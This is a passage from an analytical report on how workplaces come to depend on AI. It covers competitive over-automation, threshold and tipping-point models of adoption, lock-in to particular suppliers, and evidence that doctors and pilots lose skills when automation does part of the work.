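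Firms become dependent on AI when they also fail to keep the staff, skills and procedures they would need to work without it. Competition discourages them from keeping these, because a fallback costs money continuously and earns nothing until the AI fails. Excess automation also reduces the profit that could pay for a fallback. If one of the ten firms in the worked example spent 2 per automated task to keep its people in practice, it would lose its entire gain of 1.2 per task from automation. If all ten had stopped automating at 35% and each spent the same amount on a fallback, they would still gain 5.4. A firm that expected long outages might pay for the fallback anyway.

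The damage from losing AI can be much larger than the gain from adopting it. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) describes a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks depend on one another, so the weakest holds back the rest. Under the model's assumptions, making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times more productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them ten times less productive immediately cuts output by 68%. The loss would last longer if nobody could still do the tasks by hand, and Neely points out that people lose this ability while the automation is working well.

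Automating one job can also make it harder to staff another. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, models young workers who learn skills in one occupation that they will need in the next, as a programmer might before managing software projects. Automating the first occupation can then lead to more automation of the second, though young people can soften the effect by starting their careers elsewhere.

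### Contests in which the gains cancel out

Competition can lead to too much automation even when customers lose no income. In a second version of the model, AI also produces more per task than a person does. Each firm then expects to take sales from its rivals by automating further, but when they all do so, their market shares stay the same. More capable AI therefore increases automation without changing the rate that would be best for the firms as a group.

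There is little direct evidence that firms adopt AI because their rivals have. Goldman's tracker shows that 25% of US workplaces now use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms predicted six months earlier. Pressure from competitors could explain why firms moved faster than they planned, but so could better tools. Rajan thinks competition will eventually force companies to adopt AI more fully, but notes that many large ones are still running trials and putting off decisions about hiring and firing.

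Job applications provide a clearer case of gains cancelling out. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its members a tool that wrote a cover letter for a specific job with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares members who had the tool with members who did not, using 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs. Access to the tool made letters better matched to the job and raised the chance that an employer would get in touch by 5.2%, although the second result is not robust.

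Each job attracted an average of about 51 applications, so applicants could not all get more work by sending better letters. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. Total hiring and wages did not detectably change. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, which Cui and colleagues think may favour established freelancers over newcomers.

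The contest may leave workers worse off than if nobody had used AI. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the same site. Before AI, a letter that was one standard deviation better matched to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Letters helped employers judge ability because abler workers put more effort into them. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the ablest fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and workers were worse off overall even though they no longer spent time writing letters. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages made up for the weaker hires.

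Neither study establishes why freelancers used AI. Nearly two-thirds of those with access to the tool tried it at least once, and many may simply have wanted to save time. But their choices also affected people who did not use it, because letters written without the tool lost value too. A freelancer who gives up AI today can still write a careful letter as well as before, but employers have less reason to reward the effort because other people used AI.

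## Tipping points in adoption

A freelancer may start using AI only because rivals do, and an office worker only because colleagues do. When many people decide this way, a small difference in who starts first can determine whether hardly anyone in a workplace uses AI or nearly everyone does. Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the standard account of how this happens.

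### How one person can change the outcome

In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must do something before that person finds it worth doing. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, someone would still break the window, but the riot would end there because nobody would join a single rioter.

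Newspapers would probably report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter therefore warns, as Schelling does, against inferring people's intentions from overall results. An office where everybody uses AI may employ people with almost the same preferences as an office where only one person does.

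An even spread of thresholds is unusually fragile. If crowds of 100 formed at random in a city with these thresholds, about half of them would end with one rioter or none. But sudden jumps also occur with more ordinary distributions. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 and gradually increased its standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2. The average threshold stayed the same, so nobody could have predicted the jump from a survey of average attitudes.

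### Two steady states and a tipping point

Suppose a company has 100 writers, who each decide every month whether to pay £40 for an AI tool. Ten always use it and ten never do. Each of the other 80 has a threshold, and uses the tool only if at least that many writers used it the month before. The thresholds run from 31 to 70, with two writers at each number.

| Writers using AI this month | Writers using AI next month |
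|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 |

On a graph of next month's users against this month's, the curve meets the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, at 10, 50 and 90. The company can stay at any of these levels, but after a small disturbance it returns to 10 or 90 and moves away from 50, the tipping point. If 49 writers use AI, the number falls to 48, 46, 42, 34, 18 and finally 10. If 51 use it, the number climbs to 90 just as quickly.

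The example assumes that each additional user makes AI more attractive to the rest. In Lambiotte's model of skill erosion, each additional user makes it less attractive, because everyone's work starts to look alike. A real workplace could have both effects, and it has a tipping point of this kind only if the first effect is strong enough at some levels of adoption.

### What hysteresis means for going back

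If every £1 off the price lowers those 80 thresholds by one, the number of users stays at ten until the price reaches £19, when two writers have a threshold of 10. They join, and the number of users grows to 12, then 16, 24, 40, 72 and finally 90.

If the price then returns to £40, all 90 keep using the tool, because none of them needs more than 70 other users. Nobody leaves until the price reaches £61, which is £21 above its original level. Two writers then drop out, others follow, and use falls back to ten. This is an example of hysteresis, in which removing the cause of a change, here a £21 discount, does not reverse the change. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* finds hysteresis in a more general version of the model, which also separates people who are certain to act from those who might.

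The company relies on AI but does not depend on it, because these 90 writers can still write as well as before. They keep using it only for social reasons. Losing skills or shared knowledge could add further thresholds and make it even harder to go back to working without AI.

### Why abstaining can become more expensive

Colleagues' use of AI matters most when it changes what the job demands. Suppose each of the office's original ten writers produces 10 documents in a 40-hour week unaided and 15 with AI, and the manager sets everyone's target at the team average. When two writers use AI, the target is 11, and a writer without it has to work four extra hours a week to meet it. When eight use it, the target is 14, which takes 16 extra hours. A writer willing to work at most eight extra hours starts using AI after the fifth colleague does.

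Changing expectations about deadlines and formats can also push the remaining workers to adopt AI tools. Once most of the office can send a draft the same afternoon, clients may stop accepting one that arrives days later. If they get used to 30-page reports with charts, a careful five-page letter may look like poor work. Granovetter describes a close parallel in education, where finding suitable work without a degree gets harder as more people go to college.

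If the manager keeps the target at 10, people who use AI go home early and nobody else has to work longer. Employers can move many thresholds at once, which may be one reason AI use was so much higher among workers whose employers encouraged it. Secrecy can stop a cascade. If 60 of the 100 writers used AI at £40 a month but 15 of them hid it, their colleagues would count only 45 users, and use would shrink instead of growing.

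Widespread use can also make AI less rewarding, as happened with cover letters on Freelancer.com. Hila draws on Schelling and Granovetter to argue that separate decisions to delegate can become a shared norm of checking less. However, Hila offers no adoption data showing that this has happened.

### Experiments on social tipping

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of how large a determined minority must be to overturn a convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people were paired at random and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only what they and their partner had typed, yet every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then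 added confederates who always used a different name.

In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the population, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where the share was between 25% and 31%, most people switched. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome from failure to success.

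Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) lists estimates from other studies, from 3.5% to 40%. In the simulations in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), people with longer memories were generally harder to shift, and a minority just large enough to win could take so long to do so that a short study would record a failure.

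In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tested whether groups would abandon a norm without any participants planted by the researchers. The 1,020 students played in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over time each student's preference switched to green. Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, and whoever chose the rarer colour paid more, so the first people to switch lost the most.

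In the model, the tipping point is 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*, where *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty. The model predicts that groups will change if the tipping point is below about 35% and will usually not change if it is higher.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
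| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of what members preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted 23 of the 24 outcomes in the first four conditions, and Andreoni and colleagues report that it also fits all of Centola's groups. Students who could set the penalty kept it too high, apparently to avoid a messy transition, and most of these groups stayed with a colour that had become worse for everyone.

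The same formula suggests how a workplace could get stuck with AI. Suppose every writer would gain 2 from going back to unaided work but could lose up to 10 by working differently from the others. The tipping point is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%, so the model predicts that the writers will probably keep using AI even though they would all rather stop. The poll results suggest that asking people what they want and publishing the answer would be an easy remedy.

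A later experiment found that tipping can fail completely. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which was run around the 2020 US elections. Groups first settled on a norm, and then the researchers changed the incentives to favour a new one. Groups whose options had neutral labels switched quickly, but groups with the same payoffs whose options were marked with partisan political images remained in costly disagreement. If using or refusing AI became a badge of political or professional identity, a workplace might likewise stay divided instead of tipping either way.

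How attractive an option is in itself also matters. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) had language models play a naming game and found that it took a larger committed minority to overturn a name the models favoured. Groups of one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, dropped a disfavoured name with no committed minority. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that such simulations are still an unreliable guide to human societies. Adopting AI also differs from the naming game, where the only reward comes from matching a partner, because AI can save time even for someone who works alone.

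### Early-warning signals

Near a tipping point, a system often recovers more slowly from small shocks because the forces that pull it back are weakening. Researchers look for signs of this slowdown in data, and the method spread widely after a 2009 review by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues.

In Granovetter's bell-curve example, the crowd settles at about one rioter when the standard deviation is 10. If a few more people join on impulse, only about a fifth of the increase remains after one round and about 1% after three. When the standard deviation is 12, just below the tipping point, about 70% remains after one round and 37% after three, so the effects of repeated shocks accumulate. If random disturbances of the same size arrive every round, the variance in the number of rioters is roughly double what it is at a standard deviation of 10, and each count is more like the one before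 it, a pattern called rising autocorrelation.

To use these signals for AI, researchers would need daily or weekly data, over a long period, on the share of tasks the same teams did with AI, as well as the dates of outages, price changes and new releases. In a team that mostly works without AI, the warning sign would be that extra AI use during a busy fortnight takes longer to fade each time. In a team that mostly uses AI, a slower return to it after each outage would suggest that heavy use is becoming less stable. Most surveys of AI use are too infrequent to show this, and changes in their wording, such as the Census Bureau's in November 2025, can look like changes in behaviour. Suppliers and large employers probably have better data in their usage logs.

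Early-warning signals are less reliable than their published record suggests. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 studies that applied these signals to real data. About 68% reported success, 3% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. However, most of the studies looked for signals before a shift that the researchers already knew about, and journals tend to favour positive results. This selection probably explains why none of the social science studies reported a failure.

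False alarms can arise because the same signals also appear before smooth changes and can come from outside the system. If suppliers released new models more often, AI use would fluctuate more even if no tipping point were near. Annual licences could make one month's use resemble the next because people had already paid. Dakos and colleagues suggest checking whether the outside influences show the same signals, but this only helps if those influences are independent of the system. Prices are not independent, because suppliers watch usage closely and adjust their prices to it.

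The signals are likely to miss a tipping point when change is sudden, because they work best when conditions worsen slowly. For example, if the chief executive ordered staff to use AI for every draft, a team could pass its tipping point in a day, with no gradual change beforehand to detect.

### Why an S-curve needs no tipping point

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as few non-users remain. A graph of this growth looks like a stretched S. The steep middle can appear even if nobody pays attention to what anyone else does, so it is not necessarily a tipping point.

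Another hypothetical company has 100 writers who use AI whenever it is worth more to them than it costs. Its monthly value varies between writers along a bell curve, with an average of £40 and a standard deviation of £10. The table compares these independent writers with the earlier group, who also follow their colleagues, as the price falls and then rises again.

| Monthly price | Independent writers using AI | Writers using AI who follow colleagues |
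|---|---|---|
| £61 | 2 | 10 |
| £40 | 50 | 10 |
| £19 | 98 | 90 |
| £40 again | 50 | 90 |
| £61 again | 2 | 10 |

If the price falls steadily, use among the independent writers rises along a smooth S-curve, and it falls back along the same curve when the price goes back up. Word of mouth can also produce an S-curve. If people hear about a tool from its users, it spreads fastest when about half the population has it, but someone who has found it useful need not give it up when others do.

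Published figures on AI use look more like gradual growth than a sudden jump. The share of American workers using generative AI rose by about a third in a little under two years, and Bick and colleagues found no task for which nearly everyone uses it. This makes it unlikely that whole occupations have already tipped to near-universal use. Individual workplaces could still have tipped, because the average would rise smoothly if 100 offices each jumped from 10% to 90% in different months. A sudden national jump would not prove that there was a tipping point either, since a new feature in everyone's office software could cause the same jump.

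How fast AI spreads is a poor guide to whether people could stop using it. If the price fell fast enough, the independent writers could go from 2 users to 98 in a month, and back to 2 the month after.

### What observation would settle it

In the table, the two companies differ most clearly when the price returns to £40. A convincing test would therefore remove whatever had caused people to adopt AI and see whether they stopped using it. This is difficult because someone who learned to use AI while the price was low might keep using it for reasons unrelated to colleagues.

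An experiment could separate the two explanations. An employer with many similar teams could give a free AI subscription to a randomly chosen 20% of the people in some teams, 40% in others, and 60% or 80% in the rest, then end the offer everywhere. The employer would mainly track AI use among people who never received a subscription. If there were a tipping point between 40% and 60%, their use should be much higher in the 60% teams than in the 40% teams, and stay high after the offer ended. If AI simply spread by word of mouth, their use should rise gradually with the number of colleagues who had received a subscription.

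Existing records could provide weaker evidence. Dakos and colleagues describe looking for several distinct states under the same conditions. Here, that would mean checking whether similar teams with the same tools and prices cluster at low and high levels of use, with few in between. Researchers can also fit models with and without a tipping point to the same data and compare the fits.

No study appears to have run any of these tests for AI at work. Surveys have found differences in use between groups, but these can't replace the tests because the groups' working conditions also differ. Medical secretaries, for example, may use AI less than expected simply because they handle sensitive records.

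## Why adoption becomes hard to reverse

The 90 writers who kept paying for AI after the discount ended could have gone back to unaided work if enough of them had stopped together. Agreeing to stop is not always enough, because people may have learned skills, bought equipment or reorganised their work around the option they chose. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, is the standard account of how an early choice becomes lasting. It applies more readily to the choice between rival AI suppliers than to the use of AI as a whole, which is usually much harder to give up.

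### How chance can settle a contest

In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time in random order, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, so each becomes more valuable by *r* for every person already using it.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example in which people choose between two technologies, A and B, and each user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later adopters. With no users, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8 to a person who prefers A. Once B leads by more than 20 users, its extra users add more than 2 to its value, so even this person picks B. In the same way, people who prefer B pick A once A leads by more than 20 users. After either technology gains such a lead, every newcomer chooses it, and the lead keeps growing.

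Until that happens, everyone follows their own taste, and each arrival moves the lead up or down by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk with a point of no return on each side. Here those points are leads of 21, assuming that people who value both options equally stick with their first preference. If A leads by *x* users, its chance of winning is (*x* + 21)/42. This chance starts at 50% and rises to 62% if the first five arrivals happen to prefer A, or 74% if the first ten do. A's victory would not show that A was better or that more people had wanted it.

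On average, the contest is decided after 441 arrivals, when A might have 231 users and B 210. A survey that day would show A with only 52% of users, even though B can no longer catch up. After another 1,000 arrivals, A would have 85%.

The cost of reversing the result grows just as quickly. On the day A passes the point of no return, it would take a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 to get the next person who prefers B to choose it. A thousand arrivals later, it would take more than 100. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the model, Arthur (1983) concludes that small subsidies cannot revive the losing technology, while large ones may simply drive out the winner.

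These results depend on each technology continuing to gain value as more people use it. If other users could never add more than 1.5 to the value of either technology, they could not outweigh a preference worth 2, and both technologies would survive. The model also assumes that people choose only once. Someone who pays for AI by the month can choose again every month, so a supplier's lead will keep existing customers only if leaving is difficult or expensive, or if the lead makes its product better.

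### Can a worse technology win?

In a second example from Arthur, everyone has the same preferences. The payoff from A starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each user, while the payoff from B starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so everyone else chooses it too. The 91st person gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if everyone before had chosen B.

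The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that somebody could make money by preventing this. As Puffert explains, a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. In this example, it would need to give the first 20 adopters discounts totaling about 63, and could earn that back by the 41st adopter. Free versions of AI tools may serve a similar purpose. But B's owner has to know in advance that B will improve faster, and Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee this when a technology is new.

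The best-known dispute about a real case concerns the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, points out that the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and that rivals soon offered more sensible layouts. When touch typing arrived, people learned it on QWERTY machines from the start. This gave offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more typists a reason to learn the layout. Manufacturers could switch layouts more easily than trained typists could, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

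David considered QWERTY the wrong standard, partly because US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on the later Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the problems with the Navy study. Typing speed rose by 75% among 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak and by 28% among 18 who had more training on QWERTY. But the Navy compared single tests at the start and end for the Dvorak group, and averages of four tests for the QWERTY group. The averaging at the start was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment.

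A test for the US government in the 1950s gave the opposite result. Ten typists who switched from QWERTY to a Dvorak keyboard needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they then improved more slowly than ten similar typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

Puffert accepts that retraining would probably not have been worthwhile, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. The ergonomic studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage of at most 2% to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours, someone who types for an hour each working day would need about four years to recover that time with a 10% advantage, and about 20 years with a 2% advantage. A child who has never typed would not have to retrain and might sensibly choose Dvorak.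 QWERTY can therefore be locked in, meaning that people would not choose it afresh, even if everyone who stays with it is making the right decision.

QWERTY's early success may not have been an accident. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an early Remington would have used two neighbouring typebars in succession, which could jam them. The count was 158 with QWERTY and 9,649 with an alphabetical layout. QWERTY solved a real problem, but that does not explain why people kept it after better machines had stopped jamming.

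Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people get stuck with an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of participants staying with one. But many groups in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues got stuck with a worse option.

British coal wagons are a stronger example of costly lock-in than QWERTY. According to research that Puffert cites, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, though another historian found smaller gains. Collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of them were replaced. So although each owner could see the problem, the small wagons stayed in use until the state took over both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

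### Lock-in to careless use

People can also get stuck in one way of using AI, whichever product they buy. Hila distinguishes five strategies. In "reflective augmentation", users look for objections to the AI's output and accept a conclusion only when they can reconstruct the reasoning themselves. In "collaborative synthesis", they develop the work with the AI over several rounds. In "supervisory verification", they check a finished answer before using it, while in "selective offloading" they check carefully only when a mistake would be serious. In "instrumental delegation", they accept answers unless an error is obvious.

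Users change strategy as they gain or lose trust, notice errors and get tired of checking. Hila expects people to settle into delegation if they trust AI from the start and mainly want to produce more, because they discover errors late.

Users face a prisoner's dilemma because accepting answers unchecked saves each of them time, while many of the resulting errors harm others. Hila thinks the situation can be easier in a small team. If each colleague does best by disclosing their AI use and showing their sources when everyone else does, the team can agree on a rule that nobody gains by breaking. Such agreements are harder to reach across a whole profession.

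Hila modifies Arthur's formula to describe lock-in: *U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*. Here *U* is the value of a way of working to each person who uses it, *n* is the number of users, *P* is the quality of the results and *C* is the effort required. As before, *r* is the benefit from each additional user. Hila makes quality depend on *n*, so that it falls when adoption is high, as errors spread and fewer people can still spot them.

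In an invented example, 100 people each choose between checking AI's work and delegating fully. Checking gives a quality of 10 for an effort of 2, while delegating gives a quality of 8 for an effort of 1. Once 40 people delegate, each additional one lowers the quality of delegated work by 0.1. People also gain 0.05 for each person who works the same way, perhaps because they share templates and deadlines.

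| People who delegate | Value of delegating | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 40 | 10 | 8 |
| 70 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7 | 5 |

If fewer than 20 people delegate, checking is better and delegation dies out. If more than 20 do, delegation spreads to everyone. Each person then gets 7 when they could have had 10, but anyone who goes back to checking while the others delegate gets only about 5. Without the benefit of working the same way as others, delegation would stop at 70 people, because by then its quality would have fallen enough to make checking equally worthwhile. The benefit of matching others can therefore keep a practice spreading long after its results start to get worse.

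Hila describes three possible outcomes for society. In "delegation lock-in", careful users stop checking because they cannot otherwise keep up with everyone else. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority continues to check. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions require people to show where their work came from and how they verified it. Delegation lock-in might break down if errors became common and buyers could not tell good work from bad. The paper is theoretical and has no data, so it cannot show which outcome is most likely.

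### Changing model or supplier

Someone who wants to leave a particular AI model usually has close substitutes. Many are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot take back existing copies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

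The gap between open and closed models used to be much wider. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined the results of four tests into one score and gave 39.9 to the open model Llama 2 and 75.7 to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3, also an open model, scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

Test scores may make substitutes look closer in ability than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found across 17 benchmarks that open models were about four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. An office should try a new model on its own letters and contracts before relying on its published scores.

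Trying a new model can be very easy. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes accessing the model on its release day with a general-purpose command that works with any supplier that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Kimi cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on an independent index, compared with 58 for Opus.

There are few reliable public figures on how often people switch AI tools, or on how many firms change suppliers or use several. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that consumers can easily substitute one tool for another, but did not measure how many had done so, and people may not switch even when they easily could. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated work. This is plausible because two models are easier to compare on thousands of similar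 invoices than on an unusual contract.

An office that relies on one AI assistant can find it hard to switch to another. The supplier may hold years of stored conversations and preferences. If the assistant has access to the office's email, calendar and payments, staff must connect and test each account again with its replacement. They may also have built workflows around the way one model responds, such as a chain of instructions that turns a client's email into a draft contract. Hila gives the similar example of someone who wants more privacy but stays with an integrated set of online services because colleagues use it and its parts work well together. Rules that let customers take their data elsewhere would remove only some of these obstacles.

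Suppose each of the office's eight people pays £40 a month for AI, and moving to a rival would take each of them ten hours at £30 an hour. The move would cost £2,400. A rival charging half the price would save the office £160 a month, so the office would recover the cost in 15 months. If better or cheaper models appear every few months, the office might keep waiting for the next one and never move. Its present supplier could also charge the office £100 a month more than an equally good rival, and moving would still take two years to pay for itself.

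Lock-in to a supplier could become stronger if its models improved as it gained users. Interconnects suggests that companies with closed models might pull ahead by training them directly on user feedback. This would be a case of Arthur's increasing returns, since more customers would provide more feedback, which would improve the models and attract more customers. The gaps between leading models are still small, so probably no supplier has gained a decisive lead this way yet.

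### Giving up AI altogether

Some obstacles make it very hard to stop using AI but barely affect a firm's ability to switch suppliers. Suppose a software firm has 100,000 lines of code that AI wrote and no employee has read. The firm can still switch suppliers because a rival's model can read the code too. If the firm stopped using AI, its programmers would have to study the code before they could safely change it. At 200 lines an hour, that would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

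The same difference appears in the office. In the table, its staff are assumed to lose a little output while adapting to a new model and somewhat more while adapting to a new supplier. The figures for working without AI come from the earlier comparison with the second firm.

| Invented figures | Documents a week while adjusting | Weeks needed to return to 150 | Documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model from the same supplier | 145 | 2 | 10 |
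| New supplier | 135 | 4 | 60 |
| No AI | 60 | 104 | 9,360 |

Working without AI is so hard partly because the office has changed the jobs. Its writers now spend their days briefing the AI and correcting its drafts, and the office has designed its templates and deadlines around first drafts that take minutes. It also has two fewer posts, so fewer people can share the extra work. If the remaining writers' skills have also faded through lack of use, hiring will not solve the problem at once.

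The higher target would be a problem even if all eight writers recovered their old skills overnight, because they would produce only 80 documents a week. The office would need 15 writers to produce 150 without AI, so it would have to recruit and manage seven more people or tell clients that it could no longer do all their work.

An office that relies on AI might not be able to afford the writers it would need to work without it. Suppose ten writers, each costing £30,000 a year, together used to produce 100 documents a week unaided, at about £58 per document. With AI, each document now costs about £31, including subscriptions. If competition between firms using AI has brought the price clients pay down from £60 to £35, an office that went back to unaided work would lose about £23 on every document, even if its writers were as good as ever. It could survive only if enough clients would pay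 extra for human writing.

This pressure is strongest when one office gives up AI while its rivals keep it. If they all lost AI at once, prices would probably rise, and the main obstacle would instead be the shortage of experienced writers.

Reversal is still possible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" only if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. The office could recover in two years if it had enough money and somebody to teach its staff. Like the owners of the coal wagons, though, it would have to change several things together. It would need new writers, and its clients would have to stop expecting contracts the same afternoon, because neither change would help much without the other.

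Adoption is still hard to reverse when suppliers compete, and competition may make it harder. When rival typewriter makers adopted QWERTY, an office could change brands without retraining anyone, but typists also had one more reason to learn QWERTY. Similarly, when AI suppliers accept requests in the same format, a customer can replace any one of them, which makes it safer to build a business around AI. A manager who knows that another supplier is always available may see little reason to pay for staff who can work without AI. The business could therefore change suppliers every year and still become more dependent on AI.

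## How unused skills decay and deepen delegation

Without AI, each of the office's writers would now produce about a quarter less than before they adopted it. That figure is invented, but it is close to the best-known measurement of a professional skill after AI arrived, a 21% drop in how often Polish doctors found growths during bowel examinations. If skills fade like this, people have more reason to delegate, as in Lambiotte's model. But the doctors' result is disputed, and the strongest evidence is about people who are still learning.

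### Doctors and pilots

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

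This is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Every doctor worked with AI, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall, but they could not adjust for everything. For more than a third of patients, they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

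With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain the difference. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, their results with AI should have been better than before, since randomised trials of these tools show an average gain of about 8 percentage points. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive even with the tool running.

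In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. This study was not randomised either. AI had also made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

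The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when their skills were measured again, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once AI is gone. This matters for dependence because doctors who have become less attentive may recover once they know no AI will help, while doctors who have lost the skill need retraining. Pedersen and colleagues also cite three years of data from Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring, but doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

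Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe research by Casner and Schooler in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, such as keeping track of the flight, after years of using autopilot. Their manual control of the aircraft had held up well, probably because pilots still fly by hand for a few minutes on each flight but leave much of the navigation to the computer. The evidence on manual skill is mixed, though. One of the two papers that Park and colleagues cite for it, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, is subtitled "Flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots". Nobody has randomly assigned pilots to careers with and without autopilot, so we cannot separate the effect of automation in these findings from the effects of other changes over a career.

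### Students and programmers

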